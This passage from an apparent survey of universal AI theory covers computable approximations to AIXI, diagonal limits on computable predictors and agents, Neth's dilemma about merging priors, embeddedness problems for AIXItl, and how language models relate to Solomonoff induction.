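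Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the proof by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent's value then eventually stays within ε of the optimum, where ε depends on that probability. The theorem requires the agent's mixture over environments to contain the true environment and its mixture over policies to contain its own policy.

The second requirement, a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the policy depends on the mixture that is supposed to contain it. For example, a mixture over computable policies may be incomputable, and so may the agent that uses it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI. These idealised devices answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle, and answer randomly where a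 definite answer would cause a contradiction. With them, a class of policies can contain the agent that learns from it. Self-AIXI can therefore approach AIXI's value in theory, but it too has to be approximated.

### Predicting returns directly

Kim and Lee also remove the model of the environment. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts the total discounted reward over the next H cycles directly from the history and the action under consideration. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total and otherwise takes a random one.

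AIQI learns from past totals, but each total is known only after H cycles. It therefore keeps N separate predictors, with N at least as large as H, and uses each one once every N cycles. By the time a predictor is used again, its previous total is complete.

Given a grain of truth, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum in every environment of the class. AIXI has no such guarantee for small ε, because an agent that never acts at random may stop exploring too soon. But for ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99 per cycle, the theorem behind AIQI's guarantee requires a horizon of 917 cycles, 1,307 predictors, 10,000 possible values for the predicted total, and about one random action every 10,000 cycles.

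AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's behavior. Suppose each episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and later deviates, and a small reward if it starts with any other action. If the records come from an agent that often starts with action 1 but usually deviates, AIQI learns that action 1 is a bad start. AIXI can learn the reward rule from the same records and choose action 1 at every step.

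AIQI-CTW used context trees as its predictors, with horizons of 2 to 12 cycles and 9 or 13 possible totals. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, in eight runs each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward in the same computing time. But it had 100,000 cycles to learn, while MC-AIXI-CTW had 5,000 and, on the grid, also ran fewer simulations than in the original experiments. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their result is good evidence that direct prediction needs less computation in small problems, but it does not establish that AIQI-CTW eventually plays better. The theorem does not extend to AIQI-CTW, because a context tree of fixed depth may be unable to represent the agent's true returns.

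### Training networks on random programs

All the agents in these experiments use context trees, which cannot represent most computable environments. Neural networks can represent far more patterns. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used data generated by programs running on universal Turing machines to train neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's induction, the predictive half of AIXI.

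If programs are chosen by coin flips, each program's output appears in the training data about as often as its weight in the universal mixture implies. A network that learns to predict these data as well as possible must therefore make the same predictions as the mixture, even though it never computes the sum over programs. The computation takes place during training, and each later prediction requires little more.

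Grau-Moya and colleagues tested several kinds of network, including LSTMs, which read a sequence step by step, and Transformers, the design behind current language models. They varied the complexity of the data sources and included some that were not universal. They concluded that data from universal machines are valuable for training and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from them.

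A real data generator has to limit how long its programs run, so the networks learn from a time-bounded mixture that leaves out slow programs. With longer running times, more data and larger networks, the ideal result of training would approach Solomonoff's predictor. But no theorem guarantees that training finds this ideal, and a given network has no error bound comparable to the one for CTW, which computes its smaller mixture exactly. The method covers only prediction, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions, such as ρUCT. Its network's errors would then affect every future it samples.

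## Limits on every computable approximation

Each agent described so far has weaknesses specific to its design. AIXItl depends on its axioms, for example, and MC-AIXI-CTW cannot use anything older than its context. Other weaknesses affect every computable agent. If a program can run an agent, a second program can run it too and use the agent's choices to produce data or rewards that make the agent fail.

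### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

Consider a predictor that forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. To build a sequence against it, we run the predictor on the bits so far and append the opposite of its forecast:

| Bits so far | Forecast | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result, 10101…, is one of the simplest sequences, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applies this construction, known as a diagonal argument, to every program that outputs a forecast after each finite string of bits, however much time and memory it uses. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. A predictor with an added rule for alternating bits would still get every bit of some other computable sequence wrong.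 So no computable predictor learns all computable sequences.

Predictors that output probabilities have the same problem, because the sequence can always continue with the bit given the lower probability. Legg credits Philip Dawid with observing that every forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequence. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, it rains about 70 percent of the time. In the sequence described here, a 1 never follows when the predictor gives it a probability above one half.

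Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because it is not computable. Leike proves the limit with a diagonal argument like the one that earlier ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for the speed priors.

### How much information a general predictor needs

A more limited predictor might learn only the simple sequences, where learning a sequence means making only finitely many errors on it. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

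Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's forecast, and which it therefore never learns. This sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor and an instruction to reverse each forecast. If the predictor learns everything up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's complexity cannot be much less than n. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always forecasts 0, for example, learns any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by zeros.

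Legg also describes a predictor that is barely longer than the theorem requires. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To forecast bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts bit k + 1 of the first one whose output matches the k bits seen so far. For large k, only the h endless programs print that much, and all the wrong ones have already failed to match the data. With n = 100, storing h takes about 114 bits. No program can calculate h from n for every n. If one could, the predictor would need to store only n, which takes far fewer than n bits, and this would violate the theorem.

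A single sequence can defeat all short predictors. The majority predictor in effect follows whichever of two simpler predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", has made fewer errors. In the sequence 10101…, the predictor it follows is wrong every time, so both keep making errors forever. Legg applies the same method to all predictors shorter than n bits and obtains a sequence that none of them learns, with complexity only slightly above n.

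Such sequences take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. For the 100th bit, the limit of 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Any program that prints a sequence this predictor never learns must exceed the 2^n limit for infinitely many n.

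This is less reassuring for predictors that have to run in practice, because the short predictor takes even longer than the programs it runs. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time. Reversing a forecast takes almost no time, so every fast predictor, such as context tree weighting, fails on some sequence that a program can generate almost as fast.

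### Predictors that no proof can certify

Legg's provability theorem states that for every consistent axiom system there is some level m such that, for any n above m, the system cannot prove that any given predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n.

To see why, imagine a program that goes through all proofs in the system and prints the first predictor for which it finds such a proof. Suppose the axioms and the search code take 900 bits, and n is 1,000, which takes about 18 more bits to specify. If the search succeeded, these 918 bits would describe the predictor completely. But a predictor with this ability must have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that m is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable axioms and machines.

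The argument assumes that the proved statement about the predictor is true, which consistency alone does not guarantee. If the system includes Peano arithmetic (PA), consistency is enough, because the system can prove that such a predictor needs about 1,000 bits and can also confirm, by a finite computation, that 918 bits produce this one, which is a contradiction.

Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Legg's further conclusion that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful predictors is too strong. For n = 1,000, Legg's construction gives one candidate predictor for each possible value of h, about 2^1001 in all. PA can prove that one of these candidates has the required ability, but not which one.

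The theorem does not apply directly to AIXItl, which only requires proofs that a policy's value estimates are not too high. Such a proof can exist even for a policy that learns nothing.

Legg sketches how both theorems extend to agents, because an agent must predict its rewards. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches the next bit of a sequence. An agent that eventually earns the full reward for every sequence of complexity up to n is in effect a predictor for all of them, so its complexity must also be about n.

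### No computable agent learns every environment

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether an agent can eventually behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero on average over time. The weak standard allows serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Both standards compare values from the agent's current situation, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap can count as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

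No computable policy meets even the weak standard. The proof uses an environment like the one used to prove that AIXI is incomputable. This environment simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the policy would not choose, so the policy never receives any reward, while the best policy receives 1 in every cycle. The result holds however rewards are discounted.

The limit computable version of BayesExp described earlier meets the weak standard with suitable discounting. This is consistent with the theorem because a limit computable policy need not be computable. A program that stops BayesExp's computation by a fixed rule and then acts is a computable policy, so it fails the weak standard in some environment.

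Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could meet the weak standard, though they think it unlikely. The following argument, which is not in their paper, suggests that it could not. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the environment calculates how likely the agent is to take each one given the history, then gives a reward of 1 only for the less likely one. The agent then receives at most about 0.5 per cycle on average, while a policy that always takes the rewarded action receives 1. The environment can make this calculation as long as the agent is certain to choose an action in every cycle. Randomness therefore keeps the agent from receiving no reward, but does not make it optimal.

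No policy, even an incomputable one, can meet the strong standard, at least if the discount function is computable. Suppose the discount is 0.99 per cycle, Up always gives a reward of 0.5 and Down gives none. Choosing Down 29 times in a row reduces the agent's value by about a quarter, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing this. But in another environment that otherwise has the same rewards, 29 consecutive choices of Down after that point would raise the reward for every later Down to 1. The agent never makes those choices, so its value stays at 0.5 although about 0.75 is available.

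Computability makes the difference for the weak standard. When the discount per cycle is constant, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that meets this standard. The policy goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. In cycle k, it also has a 1/k probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k cycles. If the discount instead makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, they prove that no policy, computable or not, meets the weak standard.

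AIXI also fails the weak standard. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring in some environments. A computable approximation that fails this standard is therefore not necessarily worse than AIXI.

### Approximations that may never agree

After ten zeros, the universal mixture for one machine may predict another zero, while the mixture for an odd machine predicts a one. The usual reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary is that such differences disappear with more data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two probability distributions give positive probability to exactly the same events, then with probability 1 their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. Universal mixtures meet this condition once they are rescaled into proper probabilities.

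In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that this answer is not available for computable approximations. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One example is the sequence built against the distribution, which never gives the sequence's next bit more than an even chance. If the sequence had positive probability, the distribution would eventually become nearly certain of each next bit. A different approximation may give the same sequence positive probability, and then the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not apply.

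For example, let P be the distribution for fair coin tosses, and let Q give probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses and 1/2 to a sequence of only zeros. After ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is zero is still 1/2 under P, but 0.9995 under Q. The probability that all later bits are zeros is 0 under P and about 0.999 under Q, and each further zero widens the gap. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one distribution gives positive probability to something that has probability 0 under the other, it also gives positive probability to this kind of polarisation. In the example, Q initially gives it a probability of 1/2.

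Defenders of universal prediction must therefore choose between exact mixtures, which agree with each other in the long run but cannot be computed, and computable approximations, whose predictions may depend on the choice of machine forever. The approximations also require a second arbitrary choice, the method of approximation.

One objection is that an agent can hold the exact mixture as its real belief and use an approximation only for calculation. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable beliefs, so it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to hold the incomputable mixture as its belief.

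Neth's argument shows that two approximations may disagree forever, but not that two sensible ones will. A fair coin is a poor approximation to a universal mixture. Two weighted averages over the same list of models, such as two mixtures over the same context trees, agree in the long run if both give every model a positive weight. Lasting disagreement comes from possibilities that one approximation includes and the other leaves out. Neth replies that any shared computable list excludes some computable sequences from the start, and universal prediction was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

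Zaffora Blando proves in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that two computable distributions come to agree if they agree on which infinite sequences are random. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a distribution if it passes every statistical test that a program could apply. The sequence of zeros is random relative to Q, which gives it a probability of 1/2, but not relative to P, so P and Q do not meet the condition. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use agreement to characterise two standard definitions of randomness in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*.

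Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors* proposes a way to choose a distribution on this basis. The user writes a procedure that lists strings they would be surprised to see, such as a dozen coin tosses that alternate perfectly. Lopez-Wild proves that every such procedure has a computable distribution that fits it, and argues that the resulting distributions are all about equally good in the long run. Agents can therefore reach agreement in a principled way, but only if they share assumptions about the data, which supports Neth's conclusion that no computable distribution is universal.

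The forum post *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* gives a proof, not yet peer-reviewed, that an anytime algorithm can approximate a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which would avoid part of the dilemma. Two such mixtures with different positive weights would agree in the long run, and each would have an algorithm whose answers converge to it. But an agent must stop the algorithm to act. If it stops by a fixed rule and treats the answers as its probabilities, it is again using a computable distribution, so Putnam's argument applies.

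The dilemma concerns prediction. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, no known theorem limits how much the choice of universal Turing machine affects AIXI, even when the agent is exact. Approximating AIXI therefore does not lose a guarantee that exact AIXI had.

### A game with hashes

The post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game meant to separate AIXI from AIXItl. It uses SHA-512, a hash function that turns any string into 512 random-looking bits. The hash is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the original string from it. In each round, the agent sees the hash h of a secret 256-bit string s and presses 0 or 1. It then sees s and receives a dollar if it pressed 1. The reward depends only on which button the agent presses, so it should press 1 every time.

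AIXI would probably play well. An environment program that contains the secret strings and computes their hashes needs 256 bits per round, while a program that stores the strings and hashes separately needs 768. After many rounds, nearly all the weight belongs to programs that compute hashes. When a new hash h appears, AIXI's sum includes the programs that contain the matching secret string s, although no one has seen s yet. The simplest of these programs also continue to reward pressing 1. According to the post, this is an intuitive argument and not a proof, and AIXI might sometimes press 0 to explore.

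In AIXItl, a policy must justify its value claim before s appears. To count the programs that compute hashes, it would have to establish that some s matches the new h, and there are 2^256 candidates, or about 10^77. It cannot assume a match, because VA(p) covers every possible history, including those in which the latest string is not a hash and the programs that compute hashes have no weight. A policy that cannot determine within t steps whether h is a hash must make a claim low enough to be valid in both cases.

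The policy can still count programs in which the earlier strings were hashes but the current one is random. In some of these, pressing 1 is still rewarded, and in others the reward is reversed for this round. Suppose the exception takes 40 bits to describe if it keeps the rewards unchanged and 50 bits if it reverses them. The best claim for pressing 1 is then about a thousand times higher than the best claim for pressing 0, so AIXItl presses 1. On a machine where these lengths are swapped, it presses 0 in this round and in later ones. It never learns from its losses, because every new h again looks like a possible exception.

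A commenter objects that the strings are irrelevant to the reward, so AIXItl should handle them as well as it handles pure noise. The reply is that AIXItl treats a string it cannot verify as a known non-hash, which would be evidence that the game had changed. The hash game does differ from pure noise. If the strings were pure noise, a program that treated every round alike would explain the history as well as any other. In the hash game, a program that treats all the strings as noise needs 512 extra bits for every earlier round, so the programs with an exception soon outweigh it.

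The post does not prove that AIXItl fails on any particular machine. Reversing the reward normally takes an extra instruction, so AIXItl would probably press 1 on an ordinary machine. The argument also assumes that no policy within the bounds can recognise hashes, which is plausible but unproven. If t is large enough to try all 2^256 strings, the problem disappears.

The game is better evidence against relying on guaranteed lower bounds than against computable agents in general. MC-AIXI-CTW should learn it easily, as long as the reward comes before s in each percept, so that the action is within the context when the agent predicts the reward. Its context trees would treat the strings as noise and predict the reward from the action.

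### What the theorems leave open

All the diagonal arguments depend on a class that contains the environment built to defeat the agent. In a smaller class, a computable agent may succeed in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that their weakly optimal policy can be computed with access to random numbers if every environment in the class is computable and a program can list them all. One such class consists of environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. It excludes an environment that runs a copy of the agent, because that environment's memory must grow with the history. Similarly, the error bound for context tree weighting holds because it covers only environments with a short memory.

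Choosing the right restriction is difficult. Legg observes that limiting only the time allowed to compute each sequence makes learning in the limit trivial, because the short predictor described earlier learns all such sequences. He suggests limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and also considering how quickly a predictor learns, but he expects the analysis to be much harder.

Agents may not encounter the environments that defeat them. Lattimore and Hutter note that the environment in their proof is about as complex as the agent, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. Other learning agents are an exception. An opponent with a copy of a deterministic player's program can win every round of rock-paper-scissors. If the player instead chooses at random with equal probabilities and keeps its random numbers secret, both sides break even on average. Lattimore and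 Hutter add that two learning agents could be drawn into an unlimited arms race of complexity.

The theorems on learning also concern only behavior in the limit. They do not rule out a computable agent that learns most ordinary environments within a few thousand cycles, and an agent that met every standard in the limit could still perform badly for longer than anyone could wait. Lattimore and Hutter consider short-term behavior more important in practice, but expect that even defining good short-term performance will be hard.

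## Judging a computable approximation as a model of strong AI

Strong AI means a system at least as capable as people at all the tasks people can do. An approximation to AIXI could be a model of such a system in three senses: a design to build, a description of how capable systems work, or a basis for predicting how they will behave. It can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the others. For example, nobody can build a frictionless pendulum, but its equation predicts the swing of a real one quite well.

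### Hutter's promise

Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would not by itself solve the problem of AI. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end, but a program could not find a good driver this way, because nobody has defined good driving precisely enough. He offers AIXI as the missing definition of the AI problem, and AIXItl as a computable version of the solution.

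Hutter claims that if some program of l bits and t steps per cycle outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl with the same bounds will too, in the same time up to a constant factor, which he concedes is very large. Nobody has to know what the program is or how it works, or assume anything about the environment except that it is computable. Hutter admits that he seems to have moved the AI problem to a different level without solving it in practice, but he insists that he has reduced it to "(mere) computational questions". If he is right, strong AI needs a faster search but no new ideas about perception, language or learning.

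The promise rests on an optimality theorem but leaves out one of its conditions. Outperforming people does not guarantee that a program will be chosen, because AIXItl follows the admitted policy with the highest claimed value. If a superhuman program can justify only a low claim, as might be true of a strong chess program, AIXItl would choose a weaker program with a higher claim.

Even a policy with a good estimator can lose to a worse policy, because a policy can count only the environment programs that it can show to fit the history. Suppose, in an example that is not Hutter's, that a superhuman policy has found a 1,000,000-bit program that reproduces the history, and can earn a total reward of 100 in that environment. A mediocre policy has found a program that is 10 bits shorter, in which it can earn 1. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the mediocre policy's claim is about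 ten times as high. Both claims are valid, and AIXItl follows the mediocre policy because its claim is higher.

The promise therefore requires the stronger assumption that the superhuman program also claims high values and that these claims have short enough proofs. Even then, AIXItl may lose reward by switching between policies, as it did when it abandoned its crop.

### What the constant factor hides

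A program of one million bits takes up 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo, but for that length the factor 2^l is 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had performed 10^20 steps per second since the Big Bang, the total would still be below 10^118 steps. Faster hardware would hardly help, because each doubling of speed allows programs only one bit longer. The setup would take even longer, because the proofs are longer than the programs.

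The factor is constant across cycles, but it doubles with each bit added to l, which limits how much skill and knowledge a policy can contain at the start. Hutter expects a direct implementation of AIXItl to work, at best, in toy environments.

A million bits may also be too few. Hutter considers the possibility that evolution, with its enormous computing power, has stored information in our genes that no short program could recover in a reasonable time. He compares this information to Ω, a number whose first n binary digits contain the answers to 2^n undecidable problems. The time needed to approximate those digits grows faster than any computable function of n. If human reasoning depends on something similar, nobody can derive an efficient algorithm for intelligence from a short definition such as AIXI's. Hutter takes this possibility more seriously than the objection that physics might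 not be computable. If true, it would greatly weaken the hope of eliminating the factor 2^l, though it would not refute his theorem.

### Whether the result is only exhaustive search

Critics object that the theorem is trivial because AIXItl runs every program up to a certain length, which must include the best one. They add that exhaustive search is the best method only for problems without structure, where a failed attempt gives no information about where the solution lies. Real problems have a lot of structure, so an agent with some physics built in, for instance, should easily beat one that starts with no knowledge.

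The point about structure is only partly right. The mixture ξ favours short programs, so a policy that reasons well about ξ can recognise a regular environment from a few observations. But AIXItl cannot use what it has learned to shorten its own search, so it runs up to 2^l programs in every cycle. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computational efficiency as one of his key insights. It makes the theory simple but postpones the problem of computing efficiently, which has occupied most of AI research.

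Hutter replies that a designer can supply built-in knowledge as the agent's first percept. Suppose an environment takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, but only 1,000 bits once the agent has the right textbook. Reading the textbook first reduces the bound on the total squared error of ξ's predictions from about 693,000 to about 693. A designer could supply special-purpose algorithms in the same way, though Hutter says it would then be cheating to claim that the agent had none. For practical systems, he agrees with the critics and recommends building in such algorithms from the beginning.

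The charge of triviality overlooks Hutter's rule for selecting a program, which he considers his real contribution. A list of every possible program is useless without a way to find the good ones. However, the policy with the highest justified claim need not be the best one. The theorem is therefore not trivial, but it is weaker than what Hutter promises on the basis of it.

### A standard to design towards

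Veness and colleagues treat AIXI as an optimality notion rather than an algorithm, and compare its role to that of two older principles, minimax and empirical risk minimisation. A player following the minimax principle, from game theory, chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. A learner using empirical risk minimisation, from machine learning, chooses the model with the lowest error on the training data. Both principles define the best choice when computation is unlimited, and researchers have used them to guide the design of practical algorithms that only approximate that choice.

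The comparison with minimax is helpful, but it makes AIXI look like a more practical standard than it is. Chess programmers can prove that certain lines of play cannot affect the minimax choice, and skip them. They can also compute the exact minimax value of simple endgames and check their programs against it. Nobody can check an agent against AIXI this way, even in a small environment, because AIXI's mixture still covers all programs.

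AIXI guided the design of MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that learned Pac-Man and simple card games. The agent's two main components already existed, and its designers used the theory to combine them. This is some evidence that AIXI can help designers find a good architecture, but it does not show that agents become more capable in general as their designers follow AIXI more closely.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) also starts from the formal theory but puts more weight on what it leaves out. It describes AIXItl as extraordinarily intelligent but physically infeasible. In Goertzel's view, a system with limited resources needs several kinds of learning, such as logical inference, program learning and clustering, each suited to a different kind of knowledge. When one process gets stuck, another can help by working from its intermediate results. He calls this "cognitive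 synergy".

On this view, practical systems approximate the ideal by looking for small improvements in reward. They use samples and inference to choose which actions to consider, whereas AIXItl would examine every program. Goertzel sees the human mind as one arrangement of such processes, fitted to the limits of a human brain and body. A system built this way gives up AIXItl's guarantee for every environment to be fast in the environments it is likely to meet.

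This is a better description of intelligence under limited resources than AIXItl, which contains no account of how to search well. But the evidence for Goertzel's particular design is thin. He acknowledged that nobody had built a system with human-level general intelligence, and that no theory could yet guide the design of one as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. He called it a hypothesis that following his theory was a promising route.

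### An agent that computes outside its world

AIXI and AIXItl affect their environment only through their actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change them. A real computer, however, is part of the world it acts on. It uses power, gives off heat and can break.

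AIXItl can represent part of this. Because AIXItl is computable, some environment programs in ξ simulate a room that contains a computer running it. AIXI's mixture has no such programs for AIXI, because no program can simulate AIXI exactly. But although its code is short, AIXItl is too slow to be on its own list of policies. It needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle and the list allows only t, so the policies on the list cannot predict AIXItl's choices by simulating it. The value formula also assumes that the chosen policy will go on selecting actions, whatever happens to the computer.

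Critics have devised two small games in which these assumptions matter. In the first, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo if Rob commits to dropping its own. Rob's program is too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory and accepts only a short program that will obviously drop the cargo. To win, Rob must therefore rewrite part of its own program. A simple fixed program can do this, but if Rob runs AIXItl, and AIXItl's output controls only Rob's movements, Rob never wins, however often it plays.

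One reply is that this failure comes from the wiring, since any program would also fail if its robot could not move towards Omega. We could connect AIXItl's output to Rob's memory, but AIXItl would then probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned the game. Even if it survived, it might no longer be AIXItl, in which case the theorems would not apply to it.

A more careful design avoids this. The robot saves a copy of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl has written, and then reloads the copy. The program must be in a language in which every program halts, and it must not be able to alter the copy. This should work against Omega, which inspects only eight registers and allows any code to run after the trade. A machine running AIXItl may therefore be able to rewrite its code, but the game does show that someone who understands the machine's physical situation has to design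 the connection, because AIXItl's theory does not cover it.

In the second game, Rob and Omega each get 2 points if both cooperate. If Rob exploits Omega while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Rob can find out how to exploit Omega only through a long computation, which heats its processor, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. An agent that understood this would stop computing and earn 2. AIXItl runs its whole list of programs in every cycle, so its processor is always hot, Omega defects, and AIXItl earns 1.

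Defenders of AIXItl answer that a machine that is always hot reveals nothing by its heat. If Rob cooperates in more than half of all rounds, Omega earns more than 1 on average by cooperating, so it has reason to ignore the heat. This argument holds if the opponent reconsiders its rule, but not if the opponent is committed to it. Another reply is that people cannot rewrite their brains or stop emitting heat at will either. They can't, but sharing human weaknesses is not enough to make AIXItl a model of ideal intelligence. AIXItl cannot choose how much it computes, so it cannot learn to compute less, even if it has a thermometer.

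Such games may be rare in practice, but Hutter describes a more ordinary case, in which a robot works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. By then it is too late for the robot to learn that it should have recharged. The mixture ξ includes environments in which an agent's actions stop having any effect, but the robot needs to give them enough weight before it has seen this happen. Hutter concludes that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs built-in abilities that keep it alive while it learns, just as animals have reflexes and children have guardians. This concession limits the promise for AIXItl, because its designer would have to supply some knowledge of survival before the agent's first cycle.

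### Universal agents that model themselves

The most direct fix is to use a single mixture to predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. When it considers an action, the programs that predicted that action gain weight, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

Wyeth and Hutter test the mixture's predictions in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, a rule a person would see at once. They show that for some sequence of actions, the probability the mixture gives to the correct reward does not converge to 1. The missing probability goes to programs that stop printing, rather than to the wrong reward, so the agent keeps assigning weight to the possibility that the interaction is about to end. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 makes the predictions converge in this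 and every other deterministic environment whose percepts never stop. Whether this also holds in random environments is an open problem.

The negative result reveals little about how joint AIXI would behave, because the harmful sequence of actions is not computable and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose it. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses reflective oracles so that its mixture can contain agents like itself, and which has an anytime algorithm that uses random numbers. It still assumes unlimited computation, a serious limitation that makes it unclear how it would deal with an agent that improves itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012 by treating the agent as just some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

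*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of self-prediction for worlds with several agents. Its agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, the two choices are independent, so each agent should defect. An agent that knows it is playing against a copy can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

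Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning follows from a preference for short programs. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can cover both. The mixture therefore links the agent's behavior to that of others from the start. If the true universe is in the mixture, the agent's predictions about itself and the others converge to the truth.

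These results counter the objection that universal agents cannot model themselves. But they rely on reflective oracles, so they do not lead to a program that could run at a useful scale. The embedded agents can represent their own place in the world, which AIXItl cannot, but unlike AIXItl they have no bound on their computation.

### Comparison with trained neural networks

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, just as Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Wan and Mei go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and interpret the training of language models in terms of program length. Computable functions can approximate Solomonoff's mixture, but that does not show that any particular training method produces one that does.

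*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. In the earlier example of an environment that gives a reward in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a statistical compressor can record that rewards are becoming rarer, whereas Solomonoff induction finds the short program that generates the squares and predicts every later reward. If language models only do statistical compression, they lack what makes the universal mixture powerful.

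*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) takes the most careful position, which lies between these two. It accepts that Transformers share an objective with Solomonoff's induction but finds no general mathematical equivalence. Solomonoff's method averages over programs, while a Transformer combines representations of its context through a finite set of learned transformations. The convergence theorem for Solomonoff's ideal predictor does not automatically apply to a Transformer.

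A network can be an excellent approximation to the ideal mixture on average and still fail in a complex environment, because that environment had almost no weight in training. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measure the gap between a learned predictor and the ideal mixture by η, the average number of extra bits the predictor needs to encode a sequence. Averaged over environments by weight, the extra prediction error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment, the worst case grows like η · 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program. With η = 0.001, this is about 1 when K is 10 and about a million when K is 30.

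Planning adds another problem. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies agents that choose actions using a learned approximation to a universal mixture. Suppose the action Right never appears in the training data. The network's predictions about Right then had no effect on its training loss, so they can be anything. If they overestimate the reward enough, the planner will go Right.

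Suwandi proves a bound on the resulting error in a policy's value. Call a situation poorly covered if the agent reaches it more than c times as often as the policy that produced the training data did. With total rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where δ is the probability that the agent enters a poorly covered situation. With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.08. The bound is useful because it does not require the training data to cover everything. But it assumes that η is small, and Suwandi notes that the existing comparisons between Transformers and Solomonoff's induction do not establish this for any deployed network. A low error on unrelated text does not establish it either.

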